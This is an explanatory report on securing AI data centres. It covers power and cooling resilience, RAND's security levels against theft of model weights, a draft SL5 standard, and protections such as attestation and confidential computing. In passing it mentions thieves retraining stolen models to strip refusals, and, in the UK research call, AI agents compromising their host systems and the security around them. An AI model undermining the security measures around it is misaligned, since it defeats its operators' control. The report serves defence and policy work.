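# Security and resilience requirements for AI data centres, and the governance of computing power

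## What an AI data centre contains and how it can fail

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. An AI data centre exists mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models on large numbers of specialised chips. During training, the chips process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then run the model, which means using the weights to answer requests. The industry calls this inference or serving.

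Governments have begun to set requirements for AI data centres. Some are meant to stop thieves and foreign states from copying models, and others to keep services running through attacks and power failures. A third group would let the state see or restrict who uses large amounts of computing power ("compute"). The three kinds of requirement apply to different parts of a site and often to different companies.

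Engineers measure a data centre's size by the most electrical power it can draw. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, tracks 99 AI data centres whose computing equipment can together draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW), or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads. One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The two largest sites are Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch's pages give two figures for Colossus 2, 946 MW and 1,246 MW, so its rank is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The same ranking projects that Microsoft's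 site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

Data centre capacity is very uneven from place to place. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists 11.3 GW of operating data centres of all kinds in Virginia, 1.29 GW in London and 0.8 GW in Frankfurt. Clark (2026), in *Data centres*, told members of Parliament that the United Kingdom has about 2 GW and that the government estimates it will need around 6 GW by 2030. The country may well fall short of that, as the grid operator, NESO, forecast 5.2 GW for 2030 in its 2025 scenarios, and Computer Weekly's *Data dive* counted projects on course for 4.9 GW. The minister's wording in July 2025 was stricter, specifying at least 6 GW of "AI-capable" capacity, and much of the existing stock probably does not qualify. POST's parliamentary briefing *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?* puts the number of large British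 data centres at around 450, so the average site has a capacity of a few megawatts.

### From the grid to the chip

Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is a useful example because its permits and its builders' announcements describe it fairly fully. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes eight buildings with about 103 MW of computing equipment each, 824 MW in all, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The Nvidia chips together have roughly the computing power of a million of the company's older H100s.

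The Stargate campus in Abilene draws power from the Texas grid through two substations, one rated at 200 MW and the other at 1 GW. Crusoe, which built the campus, also installed gas turbines there. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that 360 MW of turbine capacity was complete by January 2026, and predicts that the turbines will become the backup supply once the full grid connection is live.

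Large sites follow much the same pattern from the substation onwards. Transformers lower the voltage in stages and feed an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which consists of a converter that turns alternating current into direct current, a bank of batteries, and a second converter that turns direct current back into alternating current. If the grid fails, the UPS takes over within about a fiftieth of a second. Backup generators start a few seconds later, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), so the batteries have to power the whole computing load until then.

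Distribution units then carry the power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. A rack of ordinary servers peaks at about 30 kilowatts, whereas *EasyRider* (2026) gives more than 100 for a rack of AI chips. Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin racks draw between 190 and 230, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Power supplies in the rack and regulators on the circuit boards finally lower the voltage to about one volt at the processor. Each step wastes some energy: 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack supplies and 8–12% in the final regulators.

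Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, so cooling is as necessary as power. Power usage effectiveness is the energy a whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a ratio of 1.2, a sixth of the electricity goes to cooling and losses. Some accounts describe Abilene as an 824 MW site and others as a 1.2 GW one because the smaller figure covers only the computing equipment and the larger covers the whole facility. Cooling can fail even when the power supply does not. During the winter of 2025–26, cold weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*.

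Digital controls run the switchgear, pumps, chillers and door locks. These controls are called operational technology, to distinguish them from the computers that do the customers' work. The controls have their own networks, but outside contractors often manage them remotely. *Cyber security risks for users* (2023), from NPSA, Britain's authority on physical security, treats those outside connections as a likely way in for attackers.

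### From the request to the answer

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides the computing side of a data centre into four zones: access, computing, data storage and management.

When a customer's program sends a question to a model, the question first reaches an AI gateway in the access zone. The gateway checks who is asking, counts and limits usage, filters some content, and picks a server with spare capacity. In the computing zone, a group of chips holds the model weights in very fast memory and reads through them repeatedly as it produces the answer, a fragment of a word at a time. The system may also fetch documents from the customer's files. The answer returns through the gateway, and operators often log both the question and the answer.

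The storage zone holds the training data and the master copies of the weights. Administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor the rest of the data centre. Each server has a small separate processor that lets them remotely restart the server, change its start-up settings and replace its firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware), whatever the main operating system is doing. An intruder who takes control of that processor can do the same.

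Questions and answers constantly cross the gateway, but the model's weights never need to. The weights are held in storage and in the memory of every group of chips that serves the model, so a popular model exists in many copies.

### Who controls what

No single company controls all of this at Abilene. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, a trade-directory entry, Lancium owns the campus, Crusoe built the eight buildings there and leases them to Oracle, and Oracle runs the capacity for OpenAI.

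| Party | At Abilene | What it normally controls |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium | The land and the terms of its lease |
| Developer and building operator | Crusoe | Buildings, cooling, on-site power, physical access |
| Cloud provider | Oracle | The chips and servers, and which customer gets them |
| AI developer | OpenAI | The models, the training runs, the users' accounts |
| Utility | AEP Texas | The grid connection |
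| Chip maker | Nvidia | Chip design, firmware and drivers |

Other sites divide the roles differently. At New Carlisle, Amazon designed and owns the chips, and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026).

The split matters because each party depends on others it cannot supervise. OpenAI cannot repair the cooling at Abilene, and the winter outage strained its relations with Crusoe, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Guo and Tomlinson call the general problem a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept private from everyone else, model owners want their weights kept safe on machines they don't own, and operators have to run code from customers who might be hostile.

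Which company controls what also matters to governments, because a duty is useless if the company it falls on cannot carry it out. Only the building operator and the utility can add a second power line. The AI developer can encrypt its model weights, but it relies on the cloud provider to keep unauthorised people away from the machines that decrypt them. A government that wants to know who is using a great deal of compute would do best to ask the cloud provider, which allocates the chips and bills for them, because the building operator may not know.

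### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort failures by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means keeping secrets from people who should not read them. An AI data centre loses it when, for example, an administrator copies a model's weights to an outside machine. The developer still has its model and may not notice the copying. Integrity means keeping data and systems from improper alteration. An attacker can damage it by changing some of the weights so that the model gives worse or slanted answers. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which an attack on the memory of AI chips substantially reduced a model's accuracy. Availability means that people can use the service when they need it. An attacker can end it by flooding the gateway with requests that take a lot of computing to answer, or by switching off the pumps.

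The three losses differ in how reversible they are. Operators can restart a stopped service, and they can replace a tampered model with a clean copy once somebody notices the tampering, but nobody can recall copied weights. There is therefore good reason for rules on theft to focus on prevention, while rules on outages can rely more on recovery.

Losses can also occur without an attacker, as at Abilene, where cold weather caused the damage. Some defective chips pass the factory's tests and then make calculation errors without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. These errors can spoil a model just as sabotage can. This is why security, which is protection against people who mean harm, is distinct from resilience, which is the ability to keep working through a disruption, or to recover quickly from it, whatever the cause.

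A data centre can have strong security but little resilience. For example, a site with double fences, armed guards, searches at the door and encrypted storage would be very hard to steal from. But if it had no generators and took all its power over one line from one substation, a digger that accidentally cut the line could shut it down for a day.

A data centre can also be reliable without being secure. The industry grades sites from Tier I to Tier IV by how much spare equipment they have. *Data centres* (Clark, 2025) gives the yearly downtime that each grade allows: 28.8 hours at Tier I, 1.6 hours at Tier III, where the power and cooling have a full spare, and 26 minutes at Tier IV, where every critical component has an independent backup. These figures don't measure how well a site protects secrets, so a bribed technician might still be able to steal model weights from a Tier IV site.

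Measures that improve resilience can weaken security. The trade body techUK, which Clark cites, recommends running a service from several sites so that the loss of one does not interrupt it. For an AI service, that means storing the model weights at several sites, which gives thieves more places to steal them from. Remote maintenance has a similar drawback, because an intruder could use the same connection that lets an engineer fix a chiller at night.

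### Training and serving

The harm from downtime depends on what the chips are doing. In training, thousands of them work in step on one job for days or months; Meta used 16,000 H100s to train its Llama 3 405B model. At that scale, some piece of hardware fails every day, and sometimes every hour, and Guo and Tomlinson note that one failed machine can halt a run that takes weeks. Developers therefore regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and the training state. If they save every hour, a failure at a random moment sets the run back by half an hour on average, plus the time it takes to restart. A day-long power cut delays the run by about a day.

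Serving a model is harder to pause than training one. Mughees and colleagues write that operators generally cannot defer or interrupt individual requests without breaking their promises on speed and quality. A hospital or bank that depends on a model needs answers immediately, and a saved copy of the weights is no help until it is running on working machines. Spare capacity helps, ideally at a second site with its own power.

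Idle chips are expensive whether they are used for training or serving models. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports estimates of lost revenue ranging from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute, depending on the facility and its workload. Abilene's capital cost alone, spread over an assumed five-year life, comes to about $12,000 a minute. In training, the loss falls mostly on the developer and its suppliers, who can weigh it against the price of more batteries. But when serving stops, customers suffer too, which gives a government more reason to step in.

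Training and serving therefore need different protection. A training site can tolerate a less reliable power supply, which Cleanview suggests is why Abilene could start large training runs on gas turbines before its full grid connection was ready. It needs strict secrecy because every checkpoint is a copy of the weights in progress, and strict integrity because poisoned data or undetected errors become part of the model and persist wherever it is used. It also depends less on outside connections, so its operator can close most of them and slow down the rest. A serving site has to accept requests from strangers all day, so its gateway needs constant monitoring, and its power, cooling and network links need duplicates.

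The Abilene site does both training and serving. A rule that classifies sites by size or by building will tend to require too much backup power for training and too little for serving, or the reverse, unless it also takes into account the work the machines are doing.

### What form a requirement can take

"Requirement" covers four different things. One is a statutory duty, which comes from legislation and which a company within its scope cannot decline. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, for example, oblige larger cloud providers to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems and to report incidents to a regulator. When Clark described the law in August 2025, no British statute set resilience standards for data centres as such, though the government had proposed to bring them under those regulations. The government had designated data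 centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but the designation added no duties by itself.

A condition binds only developers who want something in return, such as public land, a subsidy, a licence or a grid connection. Since December 2025 the Irish grid operator, EirGrid, has required data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes or more (roughly 10 MW) to provide generation on site or nearby as a condition of connecting. Such conditions are currently effective because grid connections are slow. Song and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build and that preparing the grid for it takes five to ten years, so developers will accept demanding terms for an earlier connection.

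Technical standards set out good practice. EN 50600 covers designing and running data centres, and ISO 27001 covers managing information security. Standards are binding only when a law, a licence or a contract refers to them, but contracts often do, and techUK reports that most data centres' customers already insist on certification. A certificate may not prove much, however. On climate risks, techUK conceded that for some operators adopting a standard looks like "a routine formality rather than a substantive commitment". The NIST draft is weaker still outside the federal government, where its use is voluntary, and it leaves the building, power and cooling to separate work.

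The last category is the voluntary commitment, a promise that a company makes without legal compulsion. The British government's Data Centre Covenant, published in October 2026, is formally voluntary. It invites developers to meet tests on matters such as environmental standards and investment in local skills. "Strategic" data centres that pass get help towards a quicker grid connection, and "exceptionally strategic" ones may run on-site generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait. These benefits make the tests effectively a condition for developers stuck in the grid queue.

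## Theft of model weights and the five security levels

Someone who steals a customer's password for an AI service can use the model only through the developer's gateway, with its filters and logs, and the developer can close the account. None of these controls apply if a thief steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, points out that besides the weights, the thief needs only chips to run the model on and the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations are arranged. A specialist may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

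Running a model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that a thousand tokens of output (about 750 words) cost less than half a cent. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can retrain the stolen copy to remove those refusals, because they depend on weights the thief can now change. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can correct its own copies but not the stolen one.

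### Five grades of attacker, five levels of defence

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from a RAND study by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. They first sorted attackers into five grades, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the resources each can put into a single operation.

| Grade of attacker | People | Time | Budget (up to) | Other advantages | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
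| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable hacker | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's existing access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100 | A year | $10 million | State powers, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
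| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5 |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

Nevo and colleagues catalogued 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine categories that include software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. A company that prevents one kind of attack is still vulnerable to the others, since even flawless software will not stop a bribed engineer.

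Each security level is the protection a system needs against the attacker category of the same number. A company reaches SL1 largely by using modern cloud services with sensible settings. SL2 requires it to apply ordinary measures well and throughout its systems, such as prompt software updates, strong log-in checks and outside reviews. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, the company lets fewer people access the weights and gives them an interface that makes copying difficult. At SL4, it builds the critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software alone.

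At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, apart from the copies in production use. Security takes priority over availability, so an engineer may not plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault. RAND's benchmarks include two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND was still more cautious about SL5 than about the lower levels, writing that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

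### How far the estimates rest on judgement

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 current staff of leading AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. The others were government and industry security specialists, former AI company staff and two experts on insider threats. The interviewees scored how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 methods. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 meant a chance above 80%. Bribery, for example, scored 1 for the two lowest grades, 4 for criminal groups and standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. The scores are for attacks on an imagined average technology company with only SL1 protections, so they do not estimate the chance of a successful attack on a leading AI developer today.

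RAND used the scores to help decide which protections belong at which level. It generally assigned a protection to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the relevant attack method, then adjusted these assignments after further rounds of comment.

The list of methods is well supported. RAND found real cases for the great majority and relied on expert testimony or close analogies for the rest. The scores have much weaker support. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the methods, some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The study also gives three different counts of the methods only states can use, with eight in one place, about a dozen in another, and nine in the table of scores.

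Interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and about purely digital attacks by weaker attackers. They disagreed about attacks by states and attacks involving physical access, suppliers or spies. Some thought SL3 was enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND warned that public cases understate what states can do, because its national security interviewees said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. RAND also did not test any of the levels against real attackers. The levels therefore reflect what specialists expect to work, and RAND offered them as a rough guide rather than a standard.

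### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has since tried to turn the top level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies use. It repeats the catalogue's wording and adds only SL5's extra requirements, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to change.

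The draft covers only measures that a company has to begin years before it needs them. The Task Force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues leave most other controls to existing frameworks for secret government systems, which later versions of the draft will map to SL5. The 43 controls are also uneven in substance, and ten of them mainly refer the reader to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains.

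One of the more demanding controls requires a developer's purchase contracts to specify chip security features, such as an identity that the factory builds into each chip, memory that the host computer cannot read, and encrypted links between chips. The developer has to negotiate these before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished design to the factory, because nobody can add circuits to a chip afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

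Another control aims to stop spies from reconstructing secret data from the faint radio and electrical signals that computers give off. Every room with network access to the protected models needs an unbroken enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling, with radio shielding and a filtered power supply. These rules come from the American specifications for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. In a finished data centre, every pipe, duct and cable that enters the hall is a potential gap, and the operator would probably have to shut down the machines to close them all.

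The third example is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network that holds the weights. It works because weights are enormous and answers are small. A two-terabyte model would pass through an ordinary 10-gigabit line in about 27 minutes. Through a line capped at one megabit a second it would take six months, yet that line could still carry some 20,000 words of text every second. (These figures are only illustrative, as the draft leaves the limit to each company.)

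The cap affects where a company builds, even though it looks easy to install. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly, so any data too large for the cap has to be moved on encrypted disks. Developers who want to train one model across several distant sites need to know, before they choose the sites, that these rules might make it impossible.

No company could prove today that it meets the draft. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough without government help. They let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but list as unresolved whether this provides any real assurance. The Task Force's projects include a further version of the standard and work with NIST and AI developers on voluntary industry standards, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

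### Research know-how

A thief who cannot get the weights may still learn how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 study, applies RAND's method to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A stolen model is useful immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

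The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how valuable know-how can be, though it is not a case of theft. Its models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute at least partly to better algorithms. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because the published training cost left out earlier research and experiments.

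Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it has no single location. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and slides, and in the heads of the people who use it, many of whom need it to do their jobs. It can also be small enough to explain over the phone, which a cap on outgoing data would not prevent. Participants in RAND's workshop noted that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked in a conversation at a party. A company also reveals some ideas by selling its product. Once it releases a model that reasons at length before answering, its rivals know that the approach works.

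Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, six of them new. The new ones include drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, recruiting or questioning former staff, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Participants rated several of the 44 as feasible even for amateurs, because they depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge into compartments, so that few people know all of it. At the second of the sequel's five levels, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments with access lists, and the fourth separates them with encryption. The fifth bars anyone from working in more than one of the top compartments, and adds travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. Few AI researchers seem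 likely to accept this. The restrictions would also damage the research, which often depends on one person combining ideas from several areas.

A company can set different levels for its weights and its know-how, such as the fourth for weights and the second for know-how. The evidence for the sequel's levels is thinner than for the original ones because it comes mainly from 20 experts, ten of whom took part remotely. Participants from ordinary cybersecurity tended to doubt that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly thought them essential.

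### Known thefts and present defences

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed case of weight theft had become public by December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's Llama in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to selected outsiders and somebody passed one on, so neither leak is evidence of how well a developer's own data centre would resist theft.

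The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence of safety, because copying can go unnoticed and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Organisations with large security budgets, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have also suffered serious breaches. A hacking group stole source code from Microsoft in 2022.

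There is some agreement that nobody has yet reached SL5. RAND called it "currently not possible" in 2024. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a leading model and protect it from a top-priority state operation. The SL5 Task Force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, states that current best practice falls short of SL5 and will probably still do so when AI can automate AI research. These sources are not independent, because Nevo was the lead author of the RAND study and the Task Force exists to promote SL5. None of them includes measurements of particular companies.

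Less is known about the middle levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers might already take the measures at the lower levels. Developers may not have installed the further measures they have pledged.

### Whether SL5 is worth pursuing

Some of RAND's own interviewees thought SL5 unattainable, and RAND's scores give that view some support. RAND estimated that an OC5 operation would have a 60–80% chance of getting digital access to a network with no outside connection, which is the centre of the SL5 design. However, a thief would have to get through every layer of security. An attacker with a 70% chance of getting through each of eight independent layers would have about a 6% chance of getting through them all. But the layers may not be independent, since one corrupt administrator might open several at once.

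Serving customers is a bigger difficulty. The network in the draft standard has no external connections, so a model on it cannot answer requests from the public, and RAND said that serving customers at SL5 would need more research. Thiergart and colleagues instead have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose model would be worth more inside the company than on sale. If that developer also ran the same model on ordinary servers for customers, a thief would take the copy from there. For now, SL5 therefore looks conceivable only for a model that stays in-house.

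Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure seems to cover the whole facility, not just the extra security, and Stargate Abilene, an ordinary commercial site, also cost tens of billions, so the added cost of SL5 is unknown. Nevo argues that companies will not pay this added cost voluntarily, because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and would fall behind rivals who spent less. The proposed solution is for the American government to pay for research and small pilot sites first, so that the country has the option of adopting SL5 if it needs to. Nevo says that having this option does not in itself slow AI progress.

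Keeping the option to activate SL5 within six months is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it would be expensive, because a developer would need the shielded halls and secure chips already in place. The developer could still postpone the measures that disrupt daily work, such as escorts, closed networks and limits on who may access the weights. RAND's interviewees argued about these measures most, so postponing them has some value.

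A further objection to guarding models is that they go out of date quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original compute. This is a good reason not to spend heavily on protecting old models. But an eighth of GPT-4's training cost is still about $10 million, ten times the budget that RAND assumes for a criminal group, so theft could give a dangerous model to people who could not afford to train one. An intruder who stays hidden for years can also steal later models. If AI begins to automate AI research, even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

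Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, can reduce the benefit of securing secret ones. RAND accepts that once a model is public, there is no point in securing particular copies of it against theft. For a secret model, the benefit of preventing theft depends on how long it takes for a public model to match it. If that takes three months, security keeps the capability out of other hands for roughly three months, which may not justify years of construction. A legal requirement to meet SL5 would therefore need regular review, or developers could be paying for extreme secrecy around a model no better than one anybody can download. Protection against tampering remains useful for both secret and public models, because a hospital that uses a public model still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy.

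## Technical protections and the research programmes behind them

The draft SL5 standard depends on chips that can prove which software they run, memory that outsiders cannot read, and devices that limit what leaves a network. Versions of all three exist, but engineers designed most of them for ordinary servers or military networks. Making them work across tens of thousands of AI chips, without slowing the chips much, is still partly a research problem.

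In January 2026 the British government asked industry and academics for help to secure AI infrastructure. *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), its call for information, announced a joint research programme of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT); the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the state; and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's technical authority on cyber security.

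The call lists four harms. An attacker might steal a model, read the sensitive data that it processes, or change a system's behaviour or disrupt its service. The fourth harm comes from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Their actions could compromise the systems they run on and the security measures around them. The programme's eight initial research areas are broader than this list suggests:

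| Research area | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Controlling what passes between networks of different trust without slowing AI work too much |
| Trusted computing | Secure start-up, and attestation of everything from the hardware to the weights and agents |
| Digital rights management for models | Preventing unauthorised copies of weights, and checking that a system runs the approved ones |
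| Verifiable confidential computing | Protecting data during processing, with better resistance to indirect leaks |
| Advanced cryptography | Techniques such as computing on data without exposing it |
| Monitoring of interconnects | Detecting intruders and stolen data on the fast links between chips, servers and storage |
| Observability | Collecting records from the whole system to detect and investigate attacks |
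| Adversarial machine learning defence | Stopping people from extracting a model or its data through its answers |

The programme is mainly about theft and tampering. The call mentions disruption, but its questions are about risks to confidentiality and integrity, and none of the eight areas deals with power or cooling.

### What followed the call

The call offered no money and closed on 28 February 2026. The government planned to use the replies to refine its research priorities and shape pilots, including structured tests of different approaches in a controlled environment. It said it might publish a short summary. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one, announced a pilot or given the programme its own budget, though some of the work may be secret.

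Two of the three partners have changed since then. In July 2026 the Prime Minister split DSIT's functions among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The announcement left unclear who would take over DSIT's share of the programme. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. The Treasury said the money would pay for tests of AI systems and for technical standards, so it is unclear whether any of it will fund secure infrastructure.

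There is also no sign that the research will soon lead to rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offered to help industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

### Proving what a machine is running

An administrator at a cloud provider, or an intruder with the same access, could replace a server's firmware with a version that secretly copies the weights. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. When the machine starts, it first runs a small program that the factory fixed permanently in the chip. This program uses the manufacturer's public key to check the digital signature on the next piece of firmware. If the signature is valid, that firmware runs and checks the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the machine stops.

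A developer in another city cannot see any of this happen. Attestation gives the developer evidence of it, usually in five steps:

1. As the server starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes.
2. A security chip folds each fingerprint into a running record, by the rule: new record = hash(old record + new fingerprint). Software can add to the record but cannot remove anything from it.
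3. The developer's checking service sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The security chip signs the number and the record with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The checking service verifies the signature and compares the record with a list of approved values. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

The last step makes attestation useful against theft, because a machine with altered firmware never receives the key. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that replied to the British call, described the same combination of attestation and key release.

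Attestation does not show that the approved software is secure. If an intruder exploits a flaw in that software after the machine has started, the machine will usually still pass the checks, because the record covers only what the machine loaded. Old firmware with a known flaw also has a valid signature, and will pass until someone removes it from the approved list.

The checks take little time because most happen at start-up. Most of the work is administrative. A server contains firmware from several suppliers, every update changes the fingerprints, and somebody has to keep the list of accepted fingerprints current for the whole cluster. If the list is wrong or the checking service fails, healthy machines cannot get their keys, which can cause an outage.

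Secure boot is routine on ordinary computers, but attestation of a complete AI cluster is much less mature. The UK government wants attestation to extend to model weights and the components of agents, and asked respondents for practical ways to adopt it.

### Protecting weights while they are in use

Encryption protects a model on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing protects the weights during the calculation. The processor sets aside a region of memory and encrypts whatever it writes there with a key that only the processor holds. The operating system can start and stop the program in that region, but it can read only scrambled data from the program's memory. An AI chip with a similar feature blocks the host computer from reading its memory, and the two encrypt the data they exchange.

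In a paper on confidential inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between using it to keep customers' questions and answers private and using it to keep the developer's weights secret from whoever runs the machines. Both uses address the "trust dilemma" that Guo and Tomlinson described.

Confidential computing is designed to protect against the cloud provider's administrators, other customers on the same machines, and intruders who have taken over the operating system. It is weak against the developer's own staff. If a corrupt engineer can get a program that outputs the weights added to the approved list, the hardware will protect it like any other approved program. Confidential computing also does not help with availability, because whoever runs the building can still turn the machine off.

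The loss of speed depends on how much data crosses an encrypted boundary. Once the weights are in an AI chip's memory, only a short question and its answer have to pass between the chip and the host, so serving a model on one chip should lose little speed. Training on thousands of chips is harder because they exchange data constantly and every link between them needs protection. There seems to be no agreed figure for the loss in large clusters, and the British call asked respondents to supply their own.

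Nvidia has sold AI chips with confidential computing since the H100, so the basic technology is available. Its known weakness is the side channel, which is indirect information that a calculation leaks, such as how long it takes, how much power it draws or which parts of memory it touches. A person in the machine room can also fit a probe between a processor and its memory modules. Some kinds of memory encryption always scramble the same data at the same address in the same way, so the probe reveals when a value repeats. Chip makers generally exclude such physical attacks from what they promise to stop.

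Even a slow side channel can give a thief the model if it leaks the decryption key and the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights. At one bit a second, extracting a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years, but extracting a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. Keys therefore need stronger protection than the weights themselves, preferably in separate hardware that does little else.

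Specialists appear to think the effort is worthwhile. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Confidential computing came fourth for importance but was not in the top six for value for money. The ranking reflects informed opinion, and three of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security tests and audits. That commercial interest is more relevant to the paper's recommendations about testing than to its view of chips.

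### Controlling copies

The British programme borrows the term "digital rights management" from the film and music industries, which use it for technology that stops customers from copying what they have bought. For AI models, it would mean storing the weights only in encrypted form, issuing short-lived keys to machines that pass attestation, and recording every key issued. A developer could then count its copies and withdraw access to any of them by refusing to renew the key. This works only if the machine cannot keep the decrypted weights or pass them on, so the scheme depends on confidential computing.

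The same machinery can help protect the integrity of model weights. If a system regularly hashes the weights it is using and compares the result with the approved value, the operator can detect changes made by an attacker. Serving software complicates this comparison because it often splits a model across many chips or converts its numbers to a smaller format, and each new arrangement needs its own approved value.

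A more ambitious proposal is a tamper-proof module for model weights, which came eighth for importance in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues. Banks already use a smaller device of this kind, the hardware security module, which is sealed and performs calculations with the keys it stores without revealing them. Many of these devices erase the keys if somebody opens the case. A module for weights would ideally protect a whole model in the same way, receiving questions and releasing only answers.

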